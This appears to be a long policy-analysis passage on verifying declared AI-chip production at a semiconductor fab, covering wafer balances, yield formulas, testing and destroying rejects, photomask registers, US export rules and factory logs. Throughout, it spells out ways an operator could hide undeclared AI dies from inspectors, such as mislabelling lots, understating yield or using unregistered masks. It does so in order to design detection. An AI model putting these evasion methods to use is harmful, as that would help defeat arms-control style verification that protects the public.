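| Test | Alarm if more than this many blanks are missing | False alarms at an honest fab | Chance of detecting 318 missing blanks in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
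| Each month separately | 150 | One in 62 years | 47% |
| Each month separately | 100 | One in 3.7 years | 91% |
| Three-month total | 260 | One in 185 years | 75% |
| Three-month total | 173 | One in 11 years | 95% |

A fixed three-month total works well only if the thefts fall within the same three months. Factories often use a running version called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine begins to drift. Each month, inspectors would take the number of missing wafers, subtract an allowance and add the result to the previous total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero:

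new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + missing wafers − allowance).

Inspectors raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. The allowance subtracted each month, here 50 wafers, is usually about half the loss they most want to detect. If no wafers are being diverted, the total keeps falling back to zero. If 106 wafers a month are disappearing, it climbs by 56 a month on average. With a limit of 126 wafers, false alarms would be about as rare as in the first row of the table, but inspectors would detect the loss after about three months on average, whenever it began.

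No test of this kind can quickly detect a small enough loss. If the cheater took 26 or 27 blank wafers a month, a simple running total would take about 32 months for the expected loss to reach three standard deviations above zero. By then about 850 wafers would be gone, enough for more than 26,000 working AI dies at the reference fab's yield. Because this theft would stay below a goal of 10,000 dies in three months, an agreement might also need a goal covering a year or longer.

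Better records would improve detection more than better statistics would. If the honest errors had a standard deviation of 10 wafers instead of 50, a loss of 106 wafers in one month would be unmistakable. But if inspectors set the limits from a fab's own past errors, the operator has an incentive to keep poor test-wafer records for a year or two to get looser limits. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the tolerance in advance and treating poor records as a violation in themselves.

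### Where the balance reads zero

Even if inspectors can account for every piece of silicon in the building, the operator can still start 318 AI wafers and record them as phone processors.

| | Declared starts | Actual starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 15,000 | 15,318 |
| Other products | 45,000 | 44,682 |
| All wafers | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The 318 wafers are recorded as phone wafers when they enter the line, during the stocktake and when they reach the finished store. The calculation does not use what the scanner printed on them, so the unexplained difference is zero for the whole fab. It is also zero for each product, as long as the operator uses the same false label throughout.

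Listing hidden wafers under a false name exposes them to random checks. Inspectors who choose lots at random from the operator's list can never choose an unreported lot. Once they have checked the list against a physical count, however, the operator has to include its hidden wafers. About one wafer in 189 on the reference fab's list of starts would then be an undeclared AI wafer.

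## Chip yield and the room it leaves for hidden output

Inspectors who examined wafers from randomly chosen lots could find AI dies recorded as phone processors, but they still would not know how many dies work on a correctly labelled AI wafer. The reference fab prints 64 dies on each AI wafer and declares that about 31 are good. If the true number were one higher, the fab would gain 15,000 undeclared AI dies in three months without starting an extra wafer.

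The published proposals mostly cover wafers, not the individual dies cut from them. Wasil and colleagues would calculate a maximum output, but that does not show how many dies work. Baker lists no check on yield, and the inventory audits that Scher and Thiergart mention would help only if they included failed dies.

### How defects determine yield

Many dies fail because of tiny defects, such as a stray particle, a pinhole in an insulating film or a sliver of metal that joins two wires. The defect density, D₀, is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. Larger dies are more likely to fail because each covers more of the wafer. A die of area A has A × D₀ fatal defects on average, so at 0.1 defects per cm² the reference fab's 8 cm² die has 0.8. The yield is the share of dies that have none, and it depends on how the defects are spread.

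The simplest formula, called Poisson, assumes that each defect lands independently of the others. Real defects cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles ruins several neighbouring chips and spares the rest. In an example from UMBC's chip-testing lecture *Economics*, 12 of the 22 chips on a wafer survive if the defects are scattered, and 17 survive if they are clustered. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan write in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* that the Poisson formula has therefore been known since 1964 to badly underestimate the yield of large chips. The other two formulas below let the defect density vary from place to place.

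| Formula | Assumption about defect density | Yield for A × D₀ = 0.8 | Good dies a month from 5,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson: e^(−A·D₀) | The same everywhere | 45% | 144,000 |
| Murphy: ((1 − e^(−A·D₀)) ÷ (A·D₀))² | Varies between zero and twice the average, with values near the average most common | 47% | 152,000 |
| Negative binomial: (1 + A·D₀/α)^(−α) | Varies along a flexible curve (a gamma distribution); a lower clustering parameter α means more clustering | 49% with α = 3 | 157,000 |

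The reference fab's yield of 49% comes from the negative binomial formula, which the US industry's 1997 roadmap adopted, according to Semiconductor Digest. Anyone who knows a die's area, its yield and α can rearrange the formula to find the defect density:

D₀ = (Y^(−1/α) − 1) × α ÷ A.

But Leachman (2014) points out in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, that a yield and an area are not enough to determine α. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range for α of about 0.3 to 7. Across that range, the yield of the same die at the same defect density would fall from 68% to 47% as α rises.

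All three formulas also leave out systematic losses, such as dies ruined by films that are too thick or thin near the wafer's edge. In most of the 11 products that Leachman analysed, these losses were larger than those from random defects.

### What one percentage point is worth

The reference fab's 5,000 AI wafers a month contain 320,000 candidate dies, so each percentage point of yield equals 3,200 dies. An operator that reports a 44% yield when the true yield is 49% hides 16,000 dies a month, which is more than the detection goal allows in three months.

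A fab that understated its yield by one percentage point would hide 10,000 dies over three months. To detect this by calculation, inspectors would need to know the defect density to within about 3%, since a rise from 0.100 to 0.103 defects per cm² would lower the yield by the same amount. Their choice of yield formula matters more, because the Poisson and negative binomial results in the table differ by nearly 14,000 dies a month.

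### Why outsiders rarely know the true yield

Yields rise as engineers find and remove causes of loss. A new process may start below 40%, according to WikiChip, and nobody can be sure how fast it will improve. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague surveyed fabs at five companies and found that yield losses fell by an average of 4% to 6.5% a month, depending on the process generation. At 4% a month, the reference fab's yield would rise by about two points in the first month. An operator that reported each month's yield one month late would hide nearly 19,000 dies in three months. The reported yields would follow a realistic curve because each was the true yield a month earlier.

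Other fabs' yields are a poor guide to what a fab's yield should be. In the same survey, one company's 180-nanometre process yielded 36% on a 0.29 cm² die, while another company's yielded 82% on a die more than twice as large. These processes are old, but they show how much yields can differ between honest fabs of the same generation.

A die with a defect may still be useful. AI processors repeat the same computing block many times, so a chipmaker can switch off a damaged block and sell the rest as a slower model. Sorting chips by what they can do is called binning. Under the negative binomial formula, about 31% of the reference fab's dies have exactly one defect. If half of those work once the damaged part is off, the fab has another 50,000 usable dies a month. An operator could report a yield of 49%, which is accurate for defect-free dies, and keep these 50,000 undeclared, five times the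 detection goal every month.

Whether a die counts as good depends on the test, because a die can pass on the wafer and then fail in packaging or during burn-in, when chips run under stress to expose weak ones. WikiChip calculates overall yield by multiplying the share of wafers that are not scrapped by the shares that survive each of these stages. Some makers may also reject dies that pass on the wafer but come from regions with many failures. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* reports that such dies are more likely to fail early, and tested a model of this effect on data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors. If the reference fab discarded 2% of its passing dies for this reason, it would lose about 9,400 in three months, almost the whole detection goal. An agreement would have to specify which test makes a die good, and count a partly working AI die as an AI chip.

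### Published yields at TSMC and SMIC

TSMC publishes little yield data that inspectors could use for comparison. In its annual report for 2025, the company says only that its 2-nanometre technology made "excellent progress" in yield. At a 2025 symposium, it showed that this process had a lower defect density than its predecessors at the same stage of development, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14, a later process, is progressing faster than the 2-nanometre process did at the same stage. Neither comparison gives a yield, and even an exact figure would mean little without the die size. At the reference fab's defect density, a 100 mm² phone processor would have a yield of 91%, while the AI die on the same process would have a yield of 49%.

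The yield figures for SMIC describe real AI processors but come from unnamed sources and analysts. An early report put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 20%. Tom's Hardware questioned that figure in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, because production at that yield would make no financial sense and it was unclear what the number measured. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of nearly 40% for the Ascend 910C and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Wccftech reported that the bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30% for the same year. For a die of 665 mm² and α = 3, the range from 20% to 40% corresponds to a twofold difference in defect density, and every outside estimate of SMIC's output carries that uncertainty. The 40% figure is especially hard to interpret because a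 910C contains two dies, many of which reportedly came from TSMC, so the figure might describe SMIC's wafers or the finished processors.

Huawei's designs give some independent evidence that yield is a problem. Its Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C used two of about 665 mm², and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield at SMIC. If SMIC did get a 40% yield on the larger die, the formula would predict about 56% on the smaller one.

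Losses in packaging are just as uncertain. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS's industry sources said roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that TSMC says yields on its largest AI chip packages exceed 98%. An operator could therefore claim heavy losses at this stage too, and inspectors would have to ask for the broken processors to check the claim.

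### Checking the reported yield against test data

Test machines produce a wafer map showing which dies passed. Failures often form patterns. Leachman lists losses along the edge, a bull's-eye in the centre, rings, and checkerboards that repeat with each scanner exposure. Sometimes the first wafer in every lot is worse than the rest. Engineers compare the maps with images of defects taken during production. In an example from NPTEL's *Module 11*, an Indian engineering course, a wafer has many defects at its centre after lithography, but the chips there pass every test, so the defects must be harmless. Fabs also measure small electrical test structures in the strips between dies and compare the results with the yield.

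Engineers use all this to estimate how many dies each problem ruined, then compare the total with the actual loss. Inspectors could ask for the same comparison. If the operator had recorded working dies as failures, no physical problem would account for them, and they would add to the unexplained loss. But honest fabs have unexplained losses too. The fabs in Leachman's survey found that supposedly identical mask sets, all within specification, gave different yields, usually for no clear reason.

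An operator that invented whole maps would probably make mistakes. Inspectors could use what Leachman calls windowing, which treats each pair of neighbouring dies as one large die that works only if both halves do. At a 49% yield, about 24% of pairs would work if the operator scattered the failures at random (0.49 × 0.49), but about 28% would work with real clustering at α = 3, because good dies also tend to sit together. The operator would also have to vary the patterns from wafer to wafer. Hwang (2004), in *Spatial Stochastic Processes for Yield and Reliability Management*, needed one statistical model for differences in defect density across a wafer and others for differences between wafers.

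A fab that wanted to cheat would do better to alter its real maps. To hide 10,000 dies among 15,000 wafers, it would have to change only two passes to failures for every three wafers. If it chose the dies at random, the falsified maps would show 26.6% of pairs working, compared with 26.8% for an honest fab with slightly more defects. There seems to be no published trial of such tests on falsified maps, but with α uncertain, a gap this small would not justify an accusation.

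Wafer maps would be more useful if a hidden chip turned up later. In the blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya explains that chips typically receive a permanent identifier during wafer testing, which encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position. If inspectors found a working processor abroad whose position was marked as a failure on the map, they would have proof of a false entry. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. A declared fab could do the same with its wafer maps. This would deter a careful operator from using hidden dies that might be captured, but inspectors would still have to find one to prove anything.

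Inspectors could also estimate the AI dies' yield from that of another product made with the same process. The phone processors pass through many of the same machines, and the phone company can confirm how many worked. But an error of one point in the phone processor's yield would shift the estimate for the AI die by about 3.4 points, or 11,000 dies a month. Inspectors would also have to guess how much defects cluster. A phone yield of 91% implies an AI yield of about 46% under the Poisson formula and 55% if α is 1. The comparison works better between two AI dies of similar size, as long as the operator has not understated both yields.

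### Testing the rejects again

Inspectors can avoid most of these calculations by testing dies that the operator says have failed. If the reference fab hid 10,000 working dies among its rejects, they would be about 2% of the 500,000 rejects it listed in three months. A random sample of 150 rejects would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die.

Inspectors need to sample rejects from many wafers because the operator could put all its false rejects on 325 wafers, or 13 lots, and report the other 14,675 honestly. If inspectors tested every reject on five random wafers, they would examine more than 150 dies but have only about a 10% chance of choosing a falsified wafer. Clustering of real defects creates the same difficulty. *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication* found that sampling plans that account for clustering differ dramatically from plans based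 on the Poisson assumption.

Inspectors will find nothing once the operator has swapped the good dies for bad ones, so they should choose their sample as soon as the fab has tested a wafer, while the dies are still joined together. They should also control the test, because good dies will fail again if the operator has set the required speed too high. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose a stricter arrangement for security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each production line's output would go to randomly assigned test sites. An agreement could require the same for AI dies, though the testers would need test programs that customers may regard as trade secrets.

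Some rejects at an honest fab will pass a full test, such as those discarded because their neighbours failed. One working die in a sample would be a reason to ask questions, and an unexplained cluster would be much more serious. The test would miss partly working dies, which would fail every time even if the operator planned to switch off the damaged blocks and use them.

### Destroying the rejects under supervision

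If inspectors watch every rejected die being destroyed, the operator gains nothing by understating its yield. A working die that it calls defective will be crushed with the others, and so will a partly working one. Inspectors then need a balance of dies:

candidate dies − dies declared good − dies destroyed − dies kept for analysis = unexplained difference

The reference fab makes 15,000 AI wafers in three months, which carry 960,000 candidate dies. If the operator declares 470,000 of them good, it has to present the other 490,000 as rejects. Each die weighs about 1.4 grams before the wafer is thinned for packaging, so the quarter's rejects weigh about 700 kilograms and would be cheap to crush.

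The proposal has precedents in plans for finished chips. Aarne and Petrie proposed sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker suggested placing inspectors and unattended surveillance equipment at sites that destroy old AI chips, or storing the chips long enough that they are obsolete before anyone could divert them. Storage would work less well for a fab's rejects, because someone would have to guard a growing stock of dies for years.

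For wafers that leave the fab uncut, inspectors would have to collect the rejects at the packaging plant, or the fab could disable each reject with a laser before shipping, if this didn't throw debris onto nearby good dies. Engineers would also want to keep some rejects to study why they failed. Inspectors could allow them to keep a limited number in a sealed store and require them to return the remains after analysis.

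An operator might hand over other silicon in place of working dies. Inspectors should match rejects to their positions on the wafer map before destruction and check the circuit pattern on a random sample. They should check scrapped AI wafers the same way, since these could supply both decoys and usable dies. The balance also depends on the number of candidate dies per wafer. If the operator declared 60 instead of 64, it could keep 60,000 dies in three months, about half of them working, and the balance would still come to zero. Inspectors can prevent this by counting the dies on a few uncut wafers.

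## Registers of photomasks and chip designs

An operator that passes off 318 AI wafers as phone processors still needs AI-chip masks to print the circuits. Inspectors could catch the false label if they knew which masks the fab owned and which lots it exposed with each one. Nobody seems to have published a full plan for a register of this information, but chip-security researchers and US export officials have worked out several of its parts.

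### From layout file to mask set

Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in a programming-like language. Software then turns the description into a network of logic gates, places the gates on a floor plan and routes wires between them (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*). The foundry receives the result as a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which is essentially a large database of polygons.

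The foundry alters the drawn polygons before printing them. According to Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification*, a mask preparation team first combines and resizes shapes and applies optical proximity correction. Light blurs very small patterns, rounding corners and shortening lines, so the software distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate and adds bars too thin to print by themselves. It may also split a crowded layer between two or more masks. The most elaborate method, inverse lithography, calculates the mask shapes backwards from the pattern wanted on the wafer. The resulting curved shapes no longer resemble the drawn layout, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, and calculating them takes considerably longer than writing the mask.

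A mask is a glass plate about 15 cm square, with a pattern four times larger than the one it prints. An electron beam draws the pattern in resist, and staff then etch it into a thin film on the plate. Any defect would appear on thousands of wafers, so the mask shop inspects each mask and repairs faults with a focused beam. The fab keeps finished masks in sealed pods in an automated store. Light and traces of chemicals slowly form a haze on them, and each cleaning wears the film a little, so the fab eventually has to replace heavily used masks.

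A design needs about 60 masks on a 16-nanometre process and about 80 at 7 or 5 nanometres. One EUV mask can cost more than $300,000, and commonly quoted prices for a full leading-edge set range from about $10 million to $30 million. A secret $15 million set used only for a hidden run of 10,000 dies would add $1,500 to the cost of each die. AI processors can sell for over $20,000, so the price of masks would not deter a determined cheater.

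TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC make most of the masks for their advanced processes in their own mask shops. Independent firms such as Photronics in the United States and Dai Nippon Printing in Japan supply other fabs. For masks made in-house, inspectors would have no outside mask maker's invoices to compare with the foundry's declaration, so an agreement would have to cover the mask shop too. Inspectors might still get records from the suppliers of blank plates and mask-writing machines. *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) found that 95% of the industry experts surveyed thought EUV masks required multi-beam writers, which very few companies build.

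### How a register would work

| Stage | Entry in the register | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design arrives | Customer, process, die size, transistor count, fingerprint of the layout | Whether the design counts as an AI chip |
| Foundry corrects the layout | Fingerprint of the data for each mask | Whether the corrected data would print the registered layout |
| Mask shop writes the mask | Serial number, date, writing machine | The machine's records; the stock of blank plates |
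| Fab loads the mask into a scanner | Mask, lot, layer and scanner | Whether the mask belongs to the lot's declared design |
| Fab retires the mask | Reason and date | Destruction of the plate |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. That last property matters to designers because anyone with the design files can work out how the chip functions and steal the design, as *ASSURE* (2020), a paper on protecting designs from foundries, points out. If the register holds the hash, the layout can stay with the foundry and its customer. If inspectors later doubted a chip, they could demand the file, check that it matched the hash, and compare it with images of a finished die.

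The nearest technical proposal is *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, which would fit the foundry's mask-preparation computers with security chips. Each time an employee edited the layout, the security chip would hash the edit together with the employee's login, the location, the time and the previous hash, and sign the result. The design company could recalculate the chain of hashes from its original file and find any edit that did not belong. When the mask shop printed the masks, it would add a serial number for the production run and print this information in an unused area of the pattern, so that every chip carried it.

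Bloom and colleagues designed the scheme to catch dishonest employees and assumed that the fab's owner was honest. Under an agreement, the owner may be the one cheating, so inspectors would have to supply and seal the security hardware themselves. They would also want hardware that resists physical tampering, which the chips in the paper are not built to do. The scheme also covers only the steps up to the mask. All wafers printed with one mask set carry the same serial number, so 318 extra wafers would look exactly like the declared ones.

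The register therefore also needs to record each time a mask goes into a scanner. Scanners and mask stores already identify masks by codes on the plates or their pods. The new requirement would be to compare the mask with the lot each time and let inspectors see the result.

### Why a false label would show

Each mask prints one fixed pattern, and no scanner setting can make a phone processor's mask print an AI die, so a controlled design always needs its own masks. If the operator declares 13 AI lots as phone lots, it must still load an AI mask for every layer of every lot. With 80 masks in a set, that is 1,040 loadings in which the mask does not match the declared product.

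The reference fab would make about 192,000 pairings of mask and lot in three months (2,400 lots × 80 masks). Inspectors checking random pairings by hand would need about 550 checks, or six a day, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,040 false ones. Examining random lots instead would take just as many checks, because the same share of lots is false. The advantage of a register is that software can check all 192,000 pairings without anyone opening a carrier or looking at a customer's circuits.

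But the software would compare only codes, and an operator could put a phone mask's code on an AI mask, so inspectors would have to look at some of the masks. A scanner prints at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time. The reference fab's AI die fills nearly all of that area, whereas a phone mask has room for up to eight copies of a 100 mm² processor. A blurred photograph would show whether a mask held one large rectangle or eight small ones without revealing the circuits. It would not distinguish an AI die from another very large die, such as a server processor, so inspectors would need a closer comparison for those.

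Mask shops already have machines that compare a finished mask with its data file. For EUV masks, the most faithful inspection uses EUV light, and experts surveyed by Fujimura and Willis expected 63% of EUV masks to undergo it in 2026, up from 30% in 2023. Swapped or added masks can also be detected by examining the wafer, using a method that Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues patented in 2021 (*ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*). It builds a three-dimensional image from measurements the fab makes during production and compares it with one built from the design file. Inspectors could adopt this method only if they trusted the measurements, which come from the operator's own machines.

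An operator could also lie when it first registers the design, by depositing the hash of an AI chip's layout under the name of a phone processor. Every later check of hashes and codes would then succeed. A hash only shows that a file has not changed since its deposit, so somebody has to look at the layout, or at least the mask, to learn what it contains.

### Files that change on the way to the mask

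Optical correction alters the layout the customer sent, so each mask's data has a different hash from the original. The same shape can also have several hashes, depending on how the file stores it. This matters for curved patterns, which mask shops are starting to write. In a survey by the industry group eBeam Initiative (2025), 77% of respondents expected leading shops to be able to make at least a limited number of such masks in volume by the end of 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) reports that the industry is still comparing ways to store the curves, including two kinds of mathematical curve and chains of short straight lines. A file converted from one of these formats to another would not match any entry in the register, even though it would print almost the same pattern.

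The register therefore needs a hash for the layout and another for each mask's data, plus evidence that the mask data was derived from the layout. Inspectors could rerun the optical correction, but this would take a large computer cluster and the foundry's exact software settings. Simulating the result would be easier. *Simulation-based verification for MPC corrected mask designs* (Unal, Duff and colleagues, 2022) describes software for a related correction, which compensates for distortions in mask-making. The software uses the target design, the corrected design and a model of the process to predict the outlines on the finished mask. Inspectors could run similar software for the optical correction and compare the predicted pattern on the wafer with the registered layout. The foundry would regard the process model as a trade secret, so the calculation would have to run on a computer from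 which neither side could copy files.

Inspectors could check a few dozen random patches of circuitry instead of simulating the whole chip, because almost any small patch would fail to match if the masks held a different product. Security researchers have a much harder task because they worry about a foundry adding a tiny malicious circuit to an otherwise correct design. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs and found that existing defences left openings for such additions, in some cases thousands. An alteration that small could not turn a phone processor into an AI processor, but it could disable a security feature that an agreement required, and checking random patches would probably miss it.

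### Shared, revised and duplicate masks

Foundries often put several customers' designs on one mask to share the cost of prototypes. A scanner can also cover part of a mask with movable blades and print only the rest. An operator could therefore place an unregistered design beside a registered one and print either. An 800 mm² die leaves no room for a second design, but two dies of about 400 mm², the size Huawei now uses, fit in one exposure, and one of them could be undeclared. The register entry for each mask should list every design on it, and inspectors should photograph the whole mask.

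Designers often revise a chip by changing only a few layers of wiring. The foundry then makes new masks for those layers and keeps the others. Each revision would need its own entry in the register, linked to the masks it shares with the last version. Most revisions correct mistakes and would need no review. An agreement could require a review whenever the die grows, or gains connections that would let it work with more memory or processors.

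It is also normal for a busy fab to keep several copies of a mask, so that different scanners can print the same layer and a spare is available while one is being cleaned. All copies come from the same data, so each plate needs its own serial number to tell them apart. An operator with an unrecorded copy of an AI mask set could use it on a hidden scanner, or give the plates false codes and use them on the main line. To find unrecorded copies, inspectors could keep a balance for masks like the one for wafers. Every blank plate that arrives would have to be still blank, in the mask store, or recorded as destroyed. Inspectors should also watch the destruction of masks that fail inspection, because the mask shop might be able to repair them.

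A register can't stop an operator from using its registered AI masks on extra wafers. The mismatch will show if the scanner's records name the true lot, but the codes will match if the operator can tell the scanner that a phone lot is one of its declared AI lots. The AI masks would then make about 2% more exposures than the declared wafers require, an excess small enough to pass for rework.

### Electron beams without masks

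An electron beam can also draw a pattern directly on a wafer, without a mask. Laboratories do this for research and small batches. It is far too slow for production, so it does not give fabs a practical way to avoid the register.

A modern mask writer takes roughly ten hours to write a complex mask. A wafer has about five times the area of a mask's pattern, so at the same speed, writing one layer of one wafer would take about 50 hours, compared with well under a minute on a scanner. To write 318 wafers with 80 layers each, the operator would need nearly 600 machines running continuously for three months. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a much faster machine with thousands of beams, and went bankrupt in 2018. An agreement could require states to declare any electron-beam machine that can handle whole wafers.

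The greater danger from electron beams is a secret mask shop. At ten hours a mask, one mask writer could produce an 80-mask set in about 33 days, and the set would print far more than 318 wafers. The cheater would also need blank plates, etching and cleaning equipment, and inspection machines, but all of this would fit in a much smaller building than a fab. Inspectors would therefore have to account for mask writers as carefully as for scanners.

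### Deciding which designs count

Export rules define AI chips mostly by performance. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exports to China for some chips below set limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance. Total processing performance combines the number of operations per second with the number of bits in each operation. A chip's layout does not directly show either figure, because processing performance depends partly on the clock rate, which the maker sets later, and the memory is added at the packaging plant.

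BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that followed the diversion of TSMC's dies to Huawei, acknowledges that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from its design file. It adds that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all. BIS therefore chose two things that are easier to check: the process generation, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packager can confirm between them. The rule uses an approximate count:

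transistors ≈ transistors per mm² that the process can make × die area in mm².

At 100 million transistors per mm², the reference fab's AI die would have 80 billion transistors and its phone processor 10 billion. The rule's basic limit is 30 billion, or 300 mm² of silicon at that density. BIS had earlier treated 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign, but it concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limit.

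A transistor count for each die would be easy to evade. A designer could split the 80 billion transistors among four dies of 200 mm², each with 20 billion, and join them in the package. BIS counts the transistors in the whole package for this reason, and a register would have to record which dies go together. Many harmless chips also have high counts, and some laptop processors have more than 50 billion transistors. An agreement could use the count to select designs, which reviewers would then check for large arrays of circuits that multiply matrices.

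Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways to share data, which would suit this review. They also want stricter checks for more critical chips. In a register, that principle could backfire if inspectors ignored the less critical designs, because a cheater would falsely label its chips as one of those. Inspectors would need to check at least the die size and masks of every design.

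### The US foundry rule

The 2025 rule comes closest to a working system of design declarations. It requires foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and so subject to the licence requirements for such chips. They can overcome the presumption in three ways.

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | Condition |
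|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies temporarily as "authorized" | The foundry reports quarterly on authorized designers |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the package, which the foundry assembles outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Packaging by an approved company | The packager | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the package |

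For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packagers. For authorized designers, the foundry must file a quarterly report listing each product's name and the quantity sold, and complete a questionnaire about the customer. An international register could use this list of products and quantities almost unchanged.

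The rest of the system relies on the foundry to report honestly. BIS does not collect layout hashes or mask records under the rule, no inspector compares the reports with what the scanners print, and the approved designers do not have to declare each design. A foundry that wanted to hide its own production could send BIS a false report.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the rule remained in force after the government stopped enforcing the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Authorized status was due to become harder to obtain on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. Designers that apply by then may keep authorized status for another 180 days.

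BIS tightened the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or packager, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade paper. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and to those whose parent companies are headquartered in any of these countries, so all of them are left with only the trusted-designer route. According to the report, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies from dividing an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. The change took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison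 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

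## Factory records and tool logs as an audit trail

Inspectors can match masks to lots only if they can trust the fab's record of what went through each machine. Most of that record is in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that directs each lot and records every step. The machines, which engineers call tools, also keep their own logs. An operator that makes 13 undeclared lots has to remove or disguise their records in both the MES and the tool logs.

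### The history of one lot

*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an engineer's description of factory automation, follows an imaginary lot through the line. When the lot enters the fab, it receives a number and a product name. The product determines the lot's route, the ordered list of steps it must go through. At each step, the manufacturing execution system (MES) finds a free tool, checks that the tool has passed its recent quality tests, and selects the recipe. A recipe sets conditions such as temperature, time, gas flow and pressure, according to Critical Manufacturing, which sells MES software.

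The transport system leaves a separate record. A patent on USPTO.report describes a log that combines lot and vehicle identifiers with the times of each transport request, loading, processing and storage.

A film on Lot 123 measures too thick after a furnace step, so the lot goes on hold until a repeat measurement shows that the first was wrong. At a later step, three wafers go ahead of the others to test the settings. An engineer then splits the lot to try several conditions and merges it afterwards. Finally, wafer 13 breaks, and someone has to check the others for debris. Each event adds an entry to the lot's history, which ends when the wafers ship.

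The transactions that Critical Manufacturing (2025) lists for its software include split, merge, rework, ship, "change quantity" and "change product". An honest fab might use "change product" to correct a mistake, but a cheater could use it to switch a lot declared as phone chips to AI chips before its first exposure, so auditors should ask about every change of product. Critical Manufacturing's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* (2024) also shows how engineers can send individual wafers from a lot down a different route as an experiment, so auditors should follow wafers as well as lots.

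### What the tools record

A large chipmaker might have 1,500 tools from 75 suppliers, some containing eight computers, according to TSMC figures quoted in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (Lapedus, 2020). One MES can communicate with all these tools because SEMI publishes standards for the messages. Cimetrix (2020), which makes software for these connections, describes all the standards below except the last.

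| SEMI standard | What it makes uniform | How an auditor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| E30 (GEM) | Basic messages about events, alarms and recipes | Read logs from different suppliers in one format |
| E87 | Carrier identifiers and the slots that hold wafers | Find extra wafers in a carrier |
| E90 | The position of each wafer inside a tool | Follow single wafers when a lot splits |
| E40 and E94 | Jobs that assign a recipe to certain wafers | See which wafers received which recipe |
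| E157 | Reports on each recipe step in each chamber | Check that a run matched its stated recipe |
| E116 | Whether a tool is working, idle or blocked | Find working time that belongs to no lot |
| E148 | Synchronised clocks | Put events from different tools in order |
| E142 | Wafer maps | Follow dies from the wafer into packages |

According to Critical Manufacturing, an E142 map can record each die's identity, its test result and where it went next. But test machines and assembly tools may number the rows and columns of dies differently (Sun, 2026, *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*). SEMI planned a ballot in August and September 2026 on a standard way to convert between the numbering schemes. Until fabs adopt one, an auditor who finds a working die in a position marked as failed will first have to rule out a numbering mismatch.

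SEMI also has security standards for tools. Amano's *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* describes E187, which sets minimum requirements for operating systems, networks and monitoring, and E188, which requires suppliers to scan equipment for malware before delivery. E187 also covers log management. According to SEMI, a later standard, E191, has tools report which operating system they run. All three help a fab keep out intruders and infected software, but they do little to stop the fab's own administrators from editing a log.

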